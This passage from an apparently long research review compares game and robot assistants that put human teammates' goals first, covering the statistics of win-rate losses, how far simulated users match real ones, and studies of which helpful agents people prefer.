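As in the survey of goals, half of the players came from the top 1% and half from the top 30%. All had more than three years' experience with the game, and each played 20 matches. The researchers randomly varied whether the teammates were Wukong or RLHG agents and did not tell the players which they had. Because the same people played with both, differences in skill between players largely cancel out.

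The opposing team was the same as in the simulated tests, so stronger opponents could not explain a lower win rate with RLHG. The researchers also slowed the agents' reactions from 193 to 320 milliseconds to bring them closer to those of strong human players.

| Average result | Top 1%: Wukong → RLHG | Top 30%: Wukong → RLHG |
|---|---|---|
| Matches won | 52% → 46.7% | 34% → 30% |
| MVP score | 8.86 → 10.28 | 7.44 → 9.10 |
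| Highlights | 0.53 → 0.87 | 0.37 → 0.75 |
| Participation rate | 0.46 → 0.58 | 0.41 → 0.59 |
| Resources | 5.3 → 6.28 | 4.98 → 5.8 |

With RLHG, the weaker players scored at least as well on all four personal goals as the stronger players did with Wukong. But they won only 30% of their matches, while the stronger players won 52%.

Gao and colleagues describe the improvements on all four goals as significant. They give a standard deviation for each score but don't say whether it measures variation between matches or between players. It appears to measure variation between players, because the standard deviation for highlights is only 0.21. Each match has a whole number of highlights, so an average of 0.53 would require a standard deviation of at least about 0.5 between matches.

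If the standard deviations measure variation between players, the 95% interval for the gain in MVP score is about 0.8 to 2.0 for the stronger group and 1.2 to 2.2 for the weaker one. The gains in highlights and participation are also too large to plausibly be due to chance. The gain in resources is less certain, with an interval of about −1 to +3 in both groups. Comparing each player's results under one agent with the same player's results under the other might narrow these intervals, but that requires the individual results.

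### Did the help lose matches?

The win rates with people were published without a margin of error, but the number of matches is enough to estimate one. Each group played 300 matches, or about 150 with each agent if the split was even. An even split fits the published percentages, which correspond exactly to 78, 70, 51 and 45 wins out of 150.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas for such comparisons. If the two agents have win rates p₁ and p₂ over n matches each, the standard error of the difference is

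√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

For both groups together, the win rates are 43% and 38.3% over 300 matches each. The standard error of the difference is about 4.0 percentage points, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or 7.9 points.

| Group | Wins with Wukong | Wins with RLHG | Loss in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 78 of 150 | 70 of 150 | 5.3 | −6 to +17 |
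| Top 30% | 51 of 150 | 45 of 150 | 4.0 | −7 to +15 |
| Both | 129 of 300 | 115 of 300 | 4.7 | −3 to +13 |

A negative loss would mean that players won more often with RLHG. The results are compatible with a small gain, no change, or a loss of one match in eight, so they do not establish whether helping the player reduced the win rate. The win rate also fell slightly in the much larger simulated test, which is a further reason not to rule out a reduction.

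These intervals treat the 600 matches as independent, although only 30 people played them. Ignoring such groupings can make results look much more precise than they are. In Miller's example of a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

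The problem is probably milder here because a strong player wins more often with either agent. That advantage cancels out when we compare the two agents, but differences in how the help affects each player do not. For example, if the true loss varied between players with a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin of error for both groups together would grow from 7.9 to about 8.6 points. The best analysis would calculate the difference between the two agents separately for each player, then use the spread of those 30 differences to find the margin of error.

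### How many matches would be enough

The number of matches needed with each agent to detect a loss of d is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a fall from 43% to 38%, d is 0.05 and n is about 1,500. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, automates this kind of calculation.

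With 300 matches per agent, the test had only about a 24% chance of detecting a 5-point loss. It could reliably detect only losses of about 11 points or more.

A test with 1,500 matches per agent would need 150 people playing 20 matches each. Gao and colleagues paid $5 per match plus $2 for a win, so paying the players would cost about $17,000. That seems affordable for a company that trained the agent on 288 GPUs. Detecting a 1-point loss would take far more matches, about 38,000 with each agent.

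Simulation is the practical way to measure losses this small. With 10,000 games per agent, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a loss of about 2 points. But this precision applies only to games with the human model, and real people may respond differently to the agent's help.

### What the human model can stand in for

With the human model, researchers can reject bad agents before anyone has to play with them, as they did with the agent trained on the simple sum of rewards. The model also makes comparing many balance weights and gate thresholds practical.

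Win rates give a rough check on how well the human model represents people. When the model plays with four Wukong agents against an identical team, it should win half its matches. In the same position, the stronger players (the top 1%) won 52% and the weaker ones 34%. The model therefore seems to be a reasonable substitute for the stronger players, at least in win rate, but is much too strong to represent the weaker ones.

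The model's policy also stays fixed, while a person may change how they play once they notice that their teammates are helping. They might take more risks because they expect protection, or stop looking after themselves. The help could then reduce task success by more or less than it did in simulation. The model also provides no measure of whether a person would enjoy the match.

Research on AI assistants has compared simulated users with real ones more directly. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested a customer-service agent that had to change or return orders in an online shop. When only the language model playing the customer changed, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%.

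They then recruited people to act as customers in 18 of the tasks, chosen so that the agent's success rates with a simulated customer were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, with an average of 50%. The average with participants from the United States was fairly close, at 45.2%, but when compared at each level of difficulty, the success rates with real and simulated customers differed by an average of 15.1 points. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with the simulated customer, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulated customer.

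Some of these gaps may be due to chance, because the simulated success rate for each task came from only five attempts. But the simulation was also less accurate for some groups. The average gap was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A model of human players in a game could likewise be accurate for strong players but misleading for beginners.

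Checking whether a simulated user is realistic is difficult. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave simulated users ten kinds of fault, such as pursuing the wrong goal, approving broken work or favouring one agent, and then applied the checks used in four earlier studies. No study's checks detected more than six faults, and some overall scores were higher for users told to accept broken work. All four sets of checks missed the favouritism, even though it changed the agents' scores and rankings.

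Zhou and colleagues propose three kinds of check: whether simulated users rank agents correctly, whether they behave like real users as a group, and whether each one keeps to the goals and character of the person it represents. Together these checks detected all ten faults, although the researchers had designed both the checks and the faults. None of the six simulators they tested was best on all three.

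The published *Honor of Kings* results cover part of the first check. The human model and the real players both got higher personal scores with RLHG than with Wukong. A fuller test would include several agents that help to different degrees and check whether the human model's scores and win rates change as much as people's do. It would also need human models of different skill levels.

### Exchange rates

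Dividing the gain by the loss gives an exchange rate, the number of MVP points a player gains per match for each win lost per 100 matches.

| Group | Gain in MVP score | Wins lost per 100 | MVP points per win lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 1.42 | 5.3 | 0.27 |
| Top 30% | 1.66 | 4.0 | 0.42 |
| Both | 1.54 | 4.7 | 0.33 |

The weaker players' apparent advantage is not a sound basis for deciding whom to help, because changing four results out of 300 would reverse it. If the weaker players had won two fewer matches with RLHG and the stronger players had won two more, the rates would have been 0.31 for the weaker players and 0.36 for the stronger players.

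The rates are unstable because the loss may be close to zero. If the true gain is 1.54, a true loss of 12.5 wins per 100, near the top of its interval, gives a rate of 0.12. A loss of 1 gives a rate of 1.54, and a loss of 0.1 gives 15.4. At zero the rate is undefined. If players actually win 3 more matches per 100 with RLHG, the rate is about −0.5, the lowest of these numbers, even though this would be the best outcome because players gain on both measures. The 95% interval for the loss therefore corresponds to any exchange rate above 0.12 or below about −0.5.

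Health economists have the same problem when they divide a treatment's extra cost by its extra benefit. In a hypothetical example from *Real-World Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* (Barr, Guggenbickler and colleagues, 2023), a cancer treatment costs about $348,000 per additional year of life. The 95% interval runs from −$372,322 to $102,390, which does not appear to contain the estimate. This happens because the treatment might not lengthen life at all. *Regression methods for cost-effectiveness analysis with different censoring times* explains that such intervals can become infinitely wide when the difference in benefit is near zero, and recommends looking at the differences in cost and benefit together.

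Barr and colleagues also describe a measure called *net benefit*, which avoids the division. For RLHG, it amounts to the gain-against-cost test for when an agent should help, applied to whole matches:

net benefit = w × (gain in MVP score) − (wins lost per 100)

where w is again the value of a point in wins per 100, here one more MVP point in every match. A positive result means that the help is worthwhile.

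| w | Net benefit | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.1 | −11 to +5 |
| 3 | 0 | −8 to +8 |
| 5 | +3.0 | −5 to +11 |
| 10 | +10.7 | +2 to +19 |

The estimate favours RLHG for players who value an MVP point at more than about 3 wins per 100 games. The interval excludes zero only for those who value it at more than about 8.5 wins. These intervals are slightly too narrow because they treat the MVP score and the win rate as independent, but a lucky run of wins would probably raise both. The calculation also leaves out the other three goals, so it understates the benefit to a player who cares about them.

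### What the players thought

Players' ratings can indicate whether the trade-off was worthwhile without anyone having to choose w. After each match, players rated their teammates from 1 ("terrible") to 5 ("perfect") on four questions.

| Question | Top 1%: Wukong → RLHG | Top 30%: Wukong → RLHG |
|---|---|---|
| Was the agents' behaviour reasonable? | 2.81 → 4.06 | 2.03 → 3.60 |
| Did they help you achieve your own goals? | 2.94 → 4.14 | 2.10 → 3.50 |
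| How was the gaming experience? | 3.06 → 4.22 | 2.40 → 4.01 |
| Overall preference | 3.06 → 4.19 | 2.65 → 3.95 |

On the question about goals, a 3 meant that the agents made no difference and a 2 meant that they slightly reduced the player's ability to achieve their goals. The weaker players therefore felt that Wukong hindered them. On the last two questions, a 3 meant "close to teaming up with human teammates". Both groups rated RLHG well above that, but they were comparing it with their memories of human teammates, because nobody in the test had any.

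RLHG's lead is between 1.1 and 1.6 points on every question, and the 95% margins on the individual ratings are between 0.2 and 0.4 points. Gao and colleagues say they calculated these margins over games, but some are too wide for that, because 150 independent ratings on a five-point scale can't give a margin much above 0.32. The researchers may have averaged each player's ratings first, which would be the better method because one person's ratings are likely to be similar. Either way, differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

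The instructions may have influenced the ratings. Before the test, players read that "your agent teammates will assist you in achieving your individual goals". The message was the same for both agents, and players did not know which one they were playing with, so the message alone can't explain why they preferred RLHG. But it could have exaggerated the difference, because a player promised help may be more disappointed when Wukong ignores them than one who expects ordinary teammates.

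Placebo experiments show that such expectations matter. Denisova and Cairns (2015), in *The Placebo Effect in Digital Games*, had 21 people play two rounds of the survival game *Don't Starve*. They told the players that the game would adapt to their skill in one round, although it had no such feature. The players reported being more immersed in that round, with an average score of 119.9 compared with 111.9 in the other round. The effect was stronger among people who had never heard of adaptive AI.

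Warning people not to expect much may not remove the effect. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023), people performed better and responded faster when they believed an AI system was helping them, even if the researchers had told them to expect it to work badly. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) found that belief in AI support improved people's ratings of performance but had no significant effect on their error rate. Personal scores from the game are therefore a useful but imperfect check on ratings. In a future test of RLHG, researchers could promise help to half of the players, describe the agents neutrally to the other half, and compare RLHG's lead in the two groups.

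The pay probably biased the ratings against RLHG. Players were told to win as much as possible and earned an extra $2 for each win, so winning may have mattered more to them than in an ordinary match. They still rated RLHG higher, even though they won less often with it. However, the incentive to prefer Wukong was small, because the 4.7-point difference in win rate was worth only about 9 cents per match.

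### How to report the gain and the loss

The gaps in this test suggest a procedure for future ones:

1. **Choose the baselines.** Compare the assistant with the original agent and also with a version trained to win alongside people, since the first comparison alone can understate the loss.

2. **Decide what loss would matter, then calculate the number of matches.** If the budget is too small, publish the smallest loss that the test could reliably detect. Give the number of players as well as the number of matches, because 1,500 matches by three people would reveal little about anyone else.

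3. **Measure several points on the trade-off curve.** Gao and colleagues tested only one version of RLHG with people, so players who might have preferred more help or less had no chance to show it. The human model can narrow the options to three or four balance weights or gate thresholds, which people can then try. More comparisons also produce more false positives, and *evalci* includes standard corrections for this.

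4. **Give the gain and the loss separately, each with an interval.** Calculate the intervals from each player's own difference between the two agents. Use net benefit, at several values of w, if a decision requires a single number.

5. **Report results by skill level and strength of opposition.** In the existing test, the loss was 1.3 points greater for the stronger group, with a margin of about 15 points either way, so we can't tell which group lost more. Measuring a difference between two equal groups takes about four times as many matches as measuring an overall loss of the same size. The opposition matters because RLHG reduced the estimated odds of winning by a little under a fifth in both groups. If that held elsewhere, the loss would be about 5 points for a player who usually wins half their matches and about 3 for one who wins 80%.

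6. **Measure harm to other people.** Put two people on the team, have the agents help only one of them, and compare the other's scores with what they achieve beside the original agent. The random assistant that serves as the baseline in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* may itself get in the bystander's way and make the trained one look less harmful. A test without any assistant would reveal this. The paper's measure of empowerment also looks only three steps ahead, while a teammate who loses an early monster in *Honor of Kings* may be weaker for several minutes, so researchers should compare the second player's scores over the whole match.

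## Whether people prefer an assistant that puts them first

Players in *Honor of Kings* rated RLHG's agents well above Wukong, although they won slightly fewer matches with RLHG's agents. RLHG changed many parts of the agents' behaviour at once, so we can't tell from the ratings which kinds of help the players liked. Mayer and colleagues' 2025 target-catching study was more controlled. It compared five versions of one simple program that differed only in how they accommodated the person.

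### Five agents with different rules

A person and an agent moved around a circular area and caught moving targets worth up to 15 points each. When the person clicked on a target, the game steered them to the best place to intercept it. Both were supposed to aim for a high team score. The area held at most 5 targets at a time in one condition and at most 15 in the other.

Each of the 287 participants played a three-minute round with each of two agents, rated both and chose the one they preferred. They then did the same in the other condition with the same two agents, shown in new colours so that participants would judge them afresh.

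All five agents planned up to three catches ahead. They changed their plan only for a gain of at least 20%, because agents that changed plans more readily had seemed erratic to people in pilot tests. This made even the agent that ignored the person fairly predictable.

| Agent | Rule | Chosen, up to 5 targets | Chosen, up to 15 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Pursues the most valuable targets without knowing which one the person has clicked | 20% | 23% |
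| Omit | Leaves the target the person has clicked and any others on the person's path | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | Like Omit, but catches targets only in the half of the area where the person isn't | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Like Omit, but pauses between targets for about as long as the person does | 50% | 54% |
| Bottom-Feeder | Like Omit, but pursues the least valuable targets | 67% | 44% |

Each percentage covers all of an agent's pairings. The other four agents usually beat Ignorant, which raised their average to about 57%. A considerate agent at 50% therefore tended to lose to the other considerate ones.

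With few targets, teams scored highest with Ignorant, and Omit was close behind. With many targets, Omit was slightly ahead, though the difference could be due to chance. Omit's consideration for the person therefore had almost no effect on the team's score, but participants chose Omit about three times as often as Ignorant.

The other rules can be more wasteful. In an invented example, four targets worth 12, 11, 10 and 1 are crossing the area, and each player has time to catch one. The person clicks on the 12. An Omit assistant catches the 11, for a team total of 23. A Bottom-Feeder assistant catches the 1, for a total of 13, and the 11 and the 10 escape. If the only targets were worth 12 and 1, either assistant would catch the 1, so Bottom-Feeder's rule would do no harm. The rule lowers the team's score when it leaves valuable targets for a person who doesn't have time to catch them.

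Divide has to pass up valuable targets on the person's side even when the person is busy with another one. This matters less when there are plenty of targets on its own side, which may be why Divide was more popular in the crowded condition. Delay loses time whenever it pauses.

Teams with the Ignorant agent did well despite its rudeness because a target counts for the team no matter who catches it. When the agent takes a target the person was heading for, the person has wasted a trip, but the team still gets the points.

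Participants' own scores were highest with Delay when there were few targets and with Bottom-Feeder when there were many. Yet in direct comparisons with Omit, only 23% chose Delay when there were few targets, and only 16% chose Bottom-Feeder when there were many. About 29 people made each comparison, so the percentages are imprecise, but both results are too lopsided to plausibly be due to chance. A designer who treated the person's own score as the human reward and selected the agent that maximized it would have picked the less popular agent both times. However, the participants' stated aim was a high team score, so they may not have cared most about their own.

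### What predicted the choice

To find out what drove these choices, Mayer and colleagues modelled the odds of choosing agent X over agent Y:

log [P(X) / P(Y)] = b₀ + b₁(X₁ − Y₁) + b₂(X₂ − Y₂) + …

Here X₁ and Y₁ are the two agents' values on the first measure, such as the number of targets each stole from the person, and b₁ is the weight of that measure. The constant b₀ allows for a general preference for the first agent played.

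Participants tended to reject agents that stole targets, though the evidence was strong only when targets were scarce. In both conditions, they preferred agents whose scores were close to their own. They seemed to mind a gap more when the agent was ahead.

Neither the person's score nor the agent's had a clear effect, but this doesn't show that scores are irrelevant. Mayer and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare the evidence for and against an effect. The factors for individual scores were between 0.8 and 1.4, and a factor of 1 favours neither side. The effects of the scores and the gap between them are also hard to separate, because whenever the agent is ahead, the gap is the agent's score minus the person's.

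The objective measures together predicted 62% of people's choices between two agents, compared with 50% for guessing. A much cruder rule is to predict that people always reject the Ignorant agent, and to toss a coin when it isn't one of the two. If all pairs of agents were equally common, this rule would be right 62% of the time with few targets and 61% with many. The detailed measures may therefore have added little to knowing which agent ignored the person.

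Participants' ratings predicted far more of their choices, 84% with few targets and 81% with many. But participants rated the two agents side by side just before choosing between them, so someone who already preferred the blue agent would probably also rate it as more fun. With many targets, the strongest predictor was "fun to play with", which is close to asking which agent they preferred. With few targets, fun had no clear effect, and the strongest predictors were feeling like a team and having a similar playing style. The strongest predictors often change like this when several ratings largely measure the same general liking.

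With few targets, participants rated Ignorant about as competent as Divide and Delay but chose it much less often, so they could recognise its skill without wanting it as a teammate. One participant described a preferred agent as "less like competition and more like a fellow teammate".

*Warmth and Competence in the Swarm* (2026) raises the same problem. People watched teams of robots and rated their competence and warmth. The researchers used these ratings, along with the teams' actual speed at the task, to predict which teams people preferred. The standardised weights were 0.92 for perceived competence, 0.74 for perceived warmth and 0.12 for speed. The low weight for speed doesn't prove that the observers cared little about performance, because performance may have influenced how competent and warm the robots seemed.

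A better test would predict a person's choice from other people's ratings, or from ratings the same person gave on another occasion. Mayer and colleagues could use their data for the second kind of test, because each participant met the same two agents in both conditions. They could check whether a participant's ratings in one condition predict that participant's choice in the other.

### When scores and mistakes matter

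*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) also found only a weak link between score and preference. In the study, 241 people played Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and can give each other only limited hints. Each person played with two of eight AI agents and rated their teamwork. Participants had a reason to care about the score because they earned a dollar for each point of their average.

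| Measure of the agent | Correlation with teamwork rating | Without the agent that plays at random |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the person | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Score with a copy of itself | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Variety of its actions | −0.09 | 0.30 |
| How strongly its actions affect its partner's next action | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| How often it discards a card known to be playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |

Some behavioural measures predicted the ratings better than the score did, but none predicted them well. Without the random agent, a correlation of 0.20 accounts for 4% of the variation in ratings, and one of 0.33 accounts for 11%. The ranking of the measures is tentative. Siu and colleagues calculated the behavioural measures from games between agents, so each agent has one value per measure, and excluding the random agent leaves only seven agents to compare. The measure with the highest correlation also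 had an advantage because it was fitted with a curve, while the others were fitted with a straight line.

The evidence about visible mistakes is more convincing. Participants could press a button when their partner's last move seemed questionable. In games between agents, about 1% of moves or fewer were plays of a card known to be unplayable. In games with people, such plays accounted for 43% of the button presses that followed the agent playing a card.

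Siu and colleagues also estimate that discarding known playable cards one percentage point more often lowers the teamwork rating by 9 points out of 35. This estimate extrapolates well beyond their data, because no agent except the random one made this mistake in more than about 0.5% of moves.

In the cooking game *Overcooked*, score mattered much more. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) first had 59 people compare two agents in five kitchens. In four, teams delivered significantly more dishes with one agent, and most people preferred that agent.

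In a second experiment, 116 people played with three agents: one whose behaviour they could set, one with fixed settings they could see, and one with hidden settings. They earned a bonus for each dish. At equal scores, they rated the controllable agent 1.39 steps more enjoyable than the one with hidden settings on a 21-step scale. Each extra dish raised enjoyment by 1.23 steps, so control added about as much enjoyment as one more dish per round. Most also chose the controllable agent for their final round.

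In three kitchens, participants tended to encourage the agent to do one job and discourage it from doing another, even though other settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that participants wanted a predictable partner. But they had only three practice rounds with the controls in each kitchen, so they may not have known which settings scored best.

These results need not contradict those of Mayer and colleagues. Omit and Ignorant had almost the same team scores, so people could hardly have chosen between them based on score. People are more likely to notice and prefer a partner that clearly helps the team do better.

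Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, likewise found that people generally rated higher-scoring agents more positively. They also show that a trained agent can be poor at supporting the strategy a person prefers. In a ring-shaped *Overcooked* kitchen, passing ingredients across the central counter is efficient. When a person tried this, the agent stood still for about 80% of the rest of the game and the team scored 0. When the person gave in and worked separately, as the agent did, the team scored 40.

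In another kitchen, two scripted players scored 408 by sharing ingredients and 306 by working separately. An agent trained with a varied group of partners scored about 295 in simulation, close to the score for working separately. People who prefer such an agent to the available alternatives might still like one that could share the work better.

Paleja and colleagues then divided 50 people into five groups. One group could edit their agent's decision rules between rounds, while another had a stronger agent that they couldn't change. Teams with the stronger agent scored significantly higher in one of two kitchens, but the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly in either kitchen. Being able to change the agent may have made up for its lower score. With only ten people in each group, though, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

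### When the agent decides who acts

If people like to contribute, they may enjoy working with an agent less as it gets better at doing everything itself. In *Who Takes the Lead?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how four language models divided the work in a maze with a person. The model and the person each had a piece, and the team finished when either piece reached the exit. On each turn, the model moved its own piece or gave the move to the person, with or without suggesting a direction.

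When they navigated alone, three of the models solved at least 98% of the mazes and the fourth, Command R, solved 22%. The table shows how often each model gave the first move to the person.

| Model | Model's route shorter | Routes equal | Person's route shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command A+ | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Command R | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |

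The three strong models usually involved the person when that helped the team, and almost never when the routes were equal. The equal-route case is similar to the coin scene, where the designer has to break a tie in the person's favour. The tie is not exact, because the person saw only part of the maze and might have taken a wrong turn. Still, a model can divide the work sensibly for the task and leave the person with nothing to do.

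When the models did let the person move first, they always suggested a direction beforehand, though the person could ignore it.

How often a model hands over control is a poor measure of how considerate it is. Command R handed over control most often when the routes were equal, but it may have done so indiscriminately because it couldn't find its own way. Its teams reached the exit in only 22.5% of those games.

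The instructions told the models to finish in as few turns as possible and did not say that their teammate was human. The results therefore don't show what the models would do if asked to make the game enjoyable for a person. The only human players were four of the paper's authors, and the study did not measure which model they preferred. Researchers could next ask other people whether they prefer a model that keeps the move when the routes are equal or one that gives it away.

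### Preferences in physical assistance

People who rely on a robot arm may need it to eat or drink, so its failures can do more harm than a bad round of *Overcooked*. In *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users*, Styler, Deng and colleagues (2024) asked ten wheelchair users to do a popcorn-making task with a robot arm. Participants controlled the arm with a joystick for the whole task in one round, and in another they let it do the fine movements itself.

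| | Joystick | Arm does fine movements |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 940 seconds | 328 seconds |
| Placed the lid at the first try | 30% | 90% |
| Never placed the lid | 20% | 0% |

The joystick was also more mentally demanding, yet seven of the ten preferred it. The other three preferred a third arrangement, in which they used the joystick but could ask for help at any point. Participants said using the joystick made them feel independent and gave them a sense of accomplishment. Doing the task themselves was one of their goals, so the faster method met only some of them.

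Some participants said they would want more help if they were tired or ill, or if the task needed precision. One mentioned staying away from a hot stove and having the robot handle hot drinks. This suggests that people would give up some control when a failure could hurt them, but a failure in the experiment could do no worse than spill popcorn kernels.

The study may also overstate how many people would prefer the joystick. Participants were attending a sports event for veterans in wheelchairs and had better use of their arms than most people who own such robots. They also always tried the joystick second, when they already knew the task.

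Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues (2026) found the opposite preference in *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*. Thirty healthy adults used brain signals, eye movements and jaw clenches to control robots in a simulated kitchen. They generally preferred full automation, in which they selected only a meal and a drink and the robot did the rest. They rated it as less work and easier to use than the two modes that gave them more control.

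The difference may come from how hard it was to exercise control. A joystick is slow but reliable, whereas the system often misreads noisy brain signals. The experiment's design also favoured automation. After a failed grasp, the fully automated robot kept trying by itself, while in the mode with the most human control the user had to select the object and give the command again. Douglas and colleagues caution that their results apply to this set of controls and may not hold for people with severe disabilities.

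When people can adjust how much an assistant helps, the starting setting matters. In part of their study, Collier and colleagues gave their 24 participants a dial that set the robot's share of control. The average share was about half, where the dial started, in 54% of trials, close to full automation in 20%, and zero in 5%. In two thirds of trials, participants never changed the setting during the task. Designers who let people set the amount of help, instead of predicting their preferences, may therefore be recording the default rather than what people want.

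None of these experiments made failure costly enough to show how much control people would give up to avoid it.

### Whether a preferred assistant serves the person

In a game, a player's preference for an agent is fairly good evidence that the agent serves them, because people play largely for enjoyment. Three minutes is a short trial, though. An agent that leaves the player every valuable target might seem generous at first but make the game boring after fifty rounds.

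Longer experience could change preferences in either direction. Collier and colleagues cite a three-week study in which people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm. At the end, they were more satisfied with manual control than with full automation, although automation took much less effort. But Styler and colleagues cite a study in which owners of robot arms preferred automation for repetitive tasks. Someone who enjoys pouring a drink by joystick during a two-hour experiment may feel differently about doing it several times a day.

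Outside games, people can like an assistant that works against their longer-term interests. *Who's in Charge?* reports high approval ratings for potentially disempowering conversations, which may be an example of this. But the paper also suggests that people may have a lasting desire to let the assistant decide. Asking the same users again after they have lived with the consequences would help distinguish these explanations.

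Replacing users' ratings with an automated judge would not necessarily solve the problem. The paper also tested a preference model, which is a program that scores an assistant's answers. Its makers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes gave the higher score to the answer with more potential to disempower the user.

In a stronger test of whether people prefer an assistant that puts them first, people would use two assistants for several weeks on tasks where failure costs them time or money. Researchers could ask them at the start and end which one they prefer, and let them switch in between. Researchers should also measure how well people do the tasks without help, because an assistant that people enjoy using could leave them less able to manage alone.
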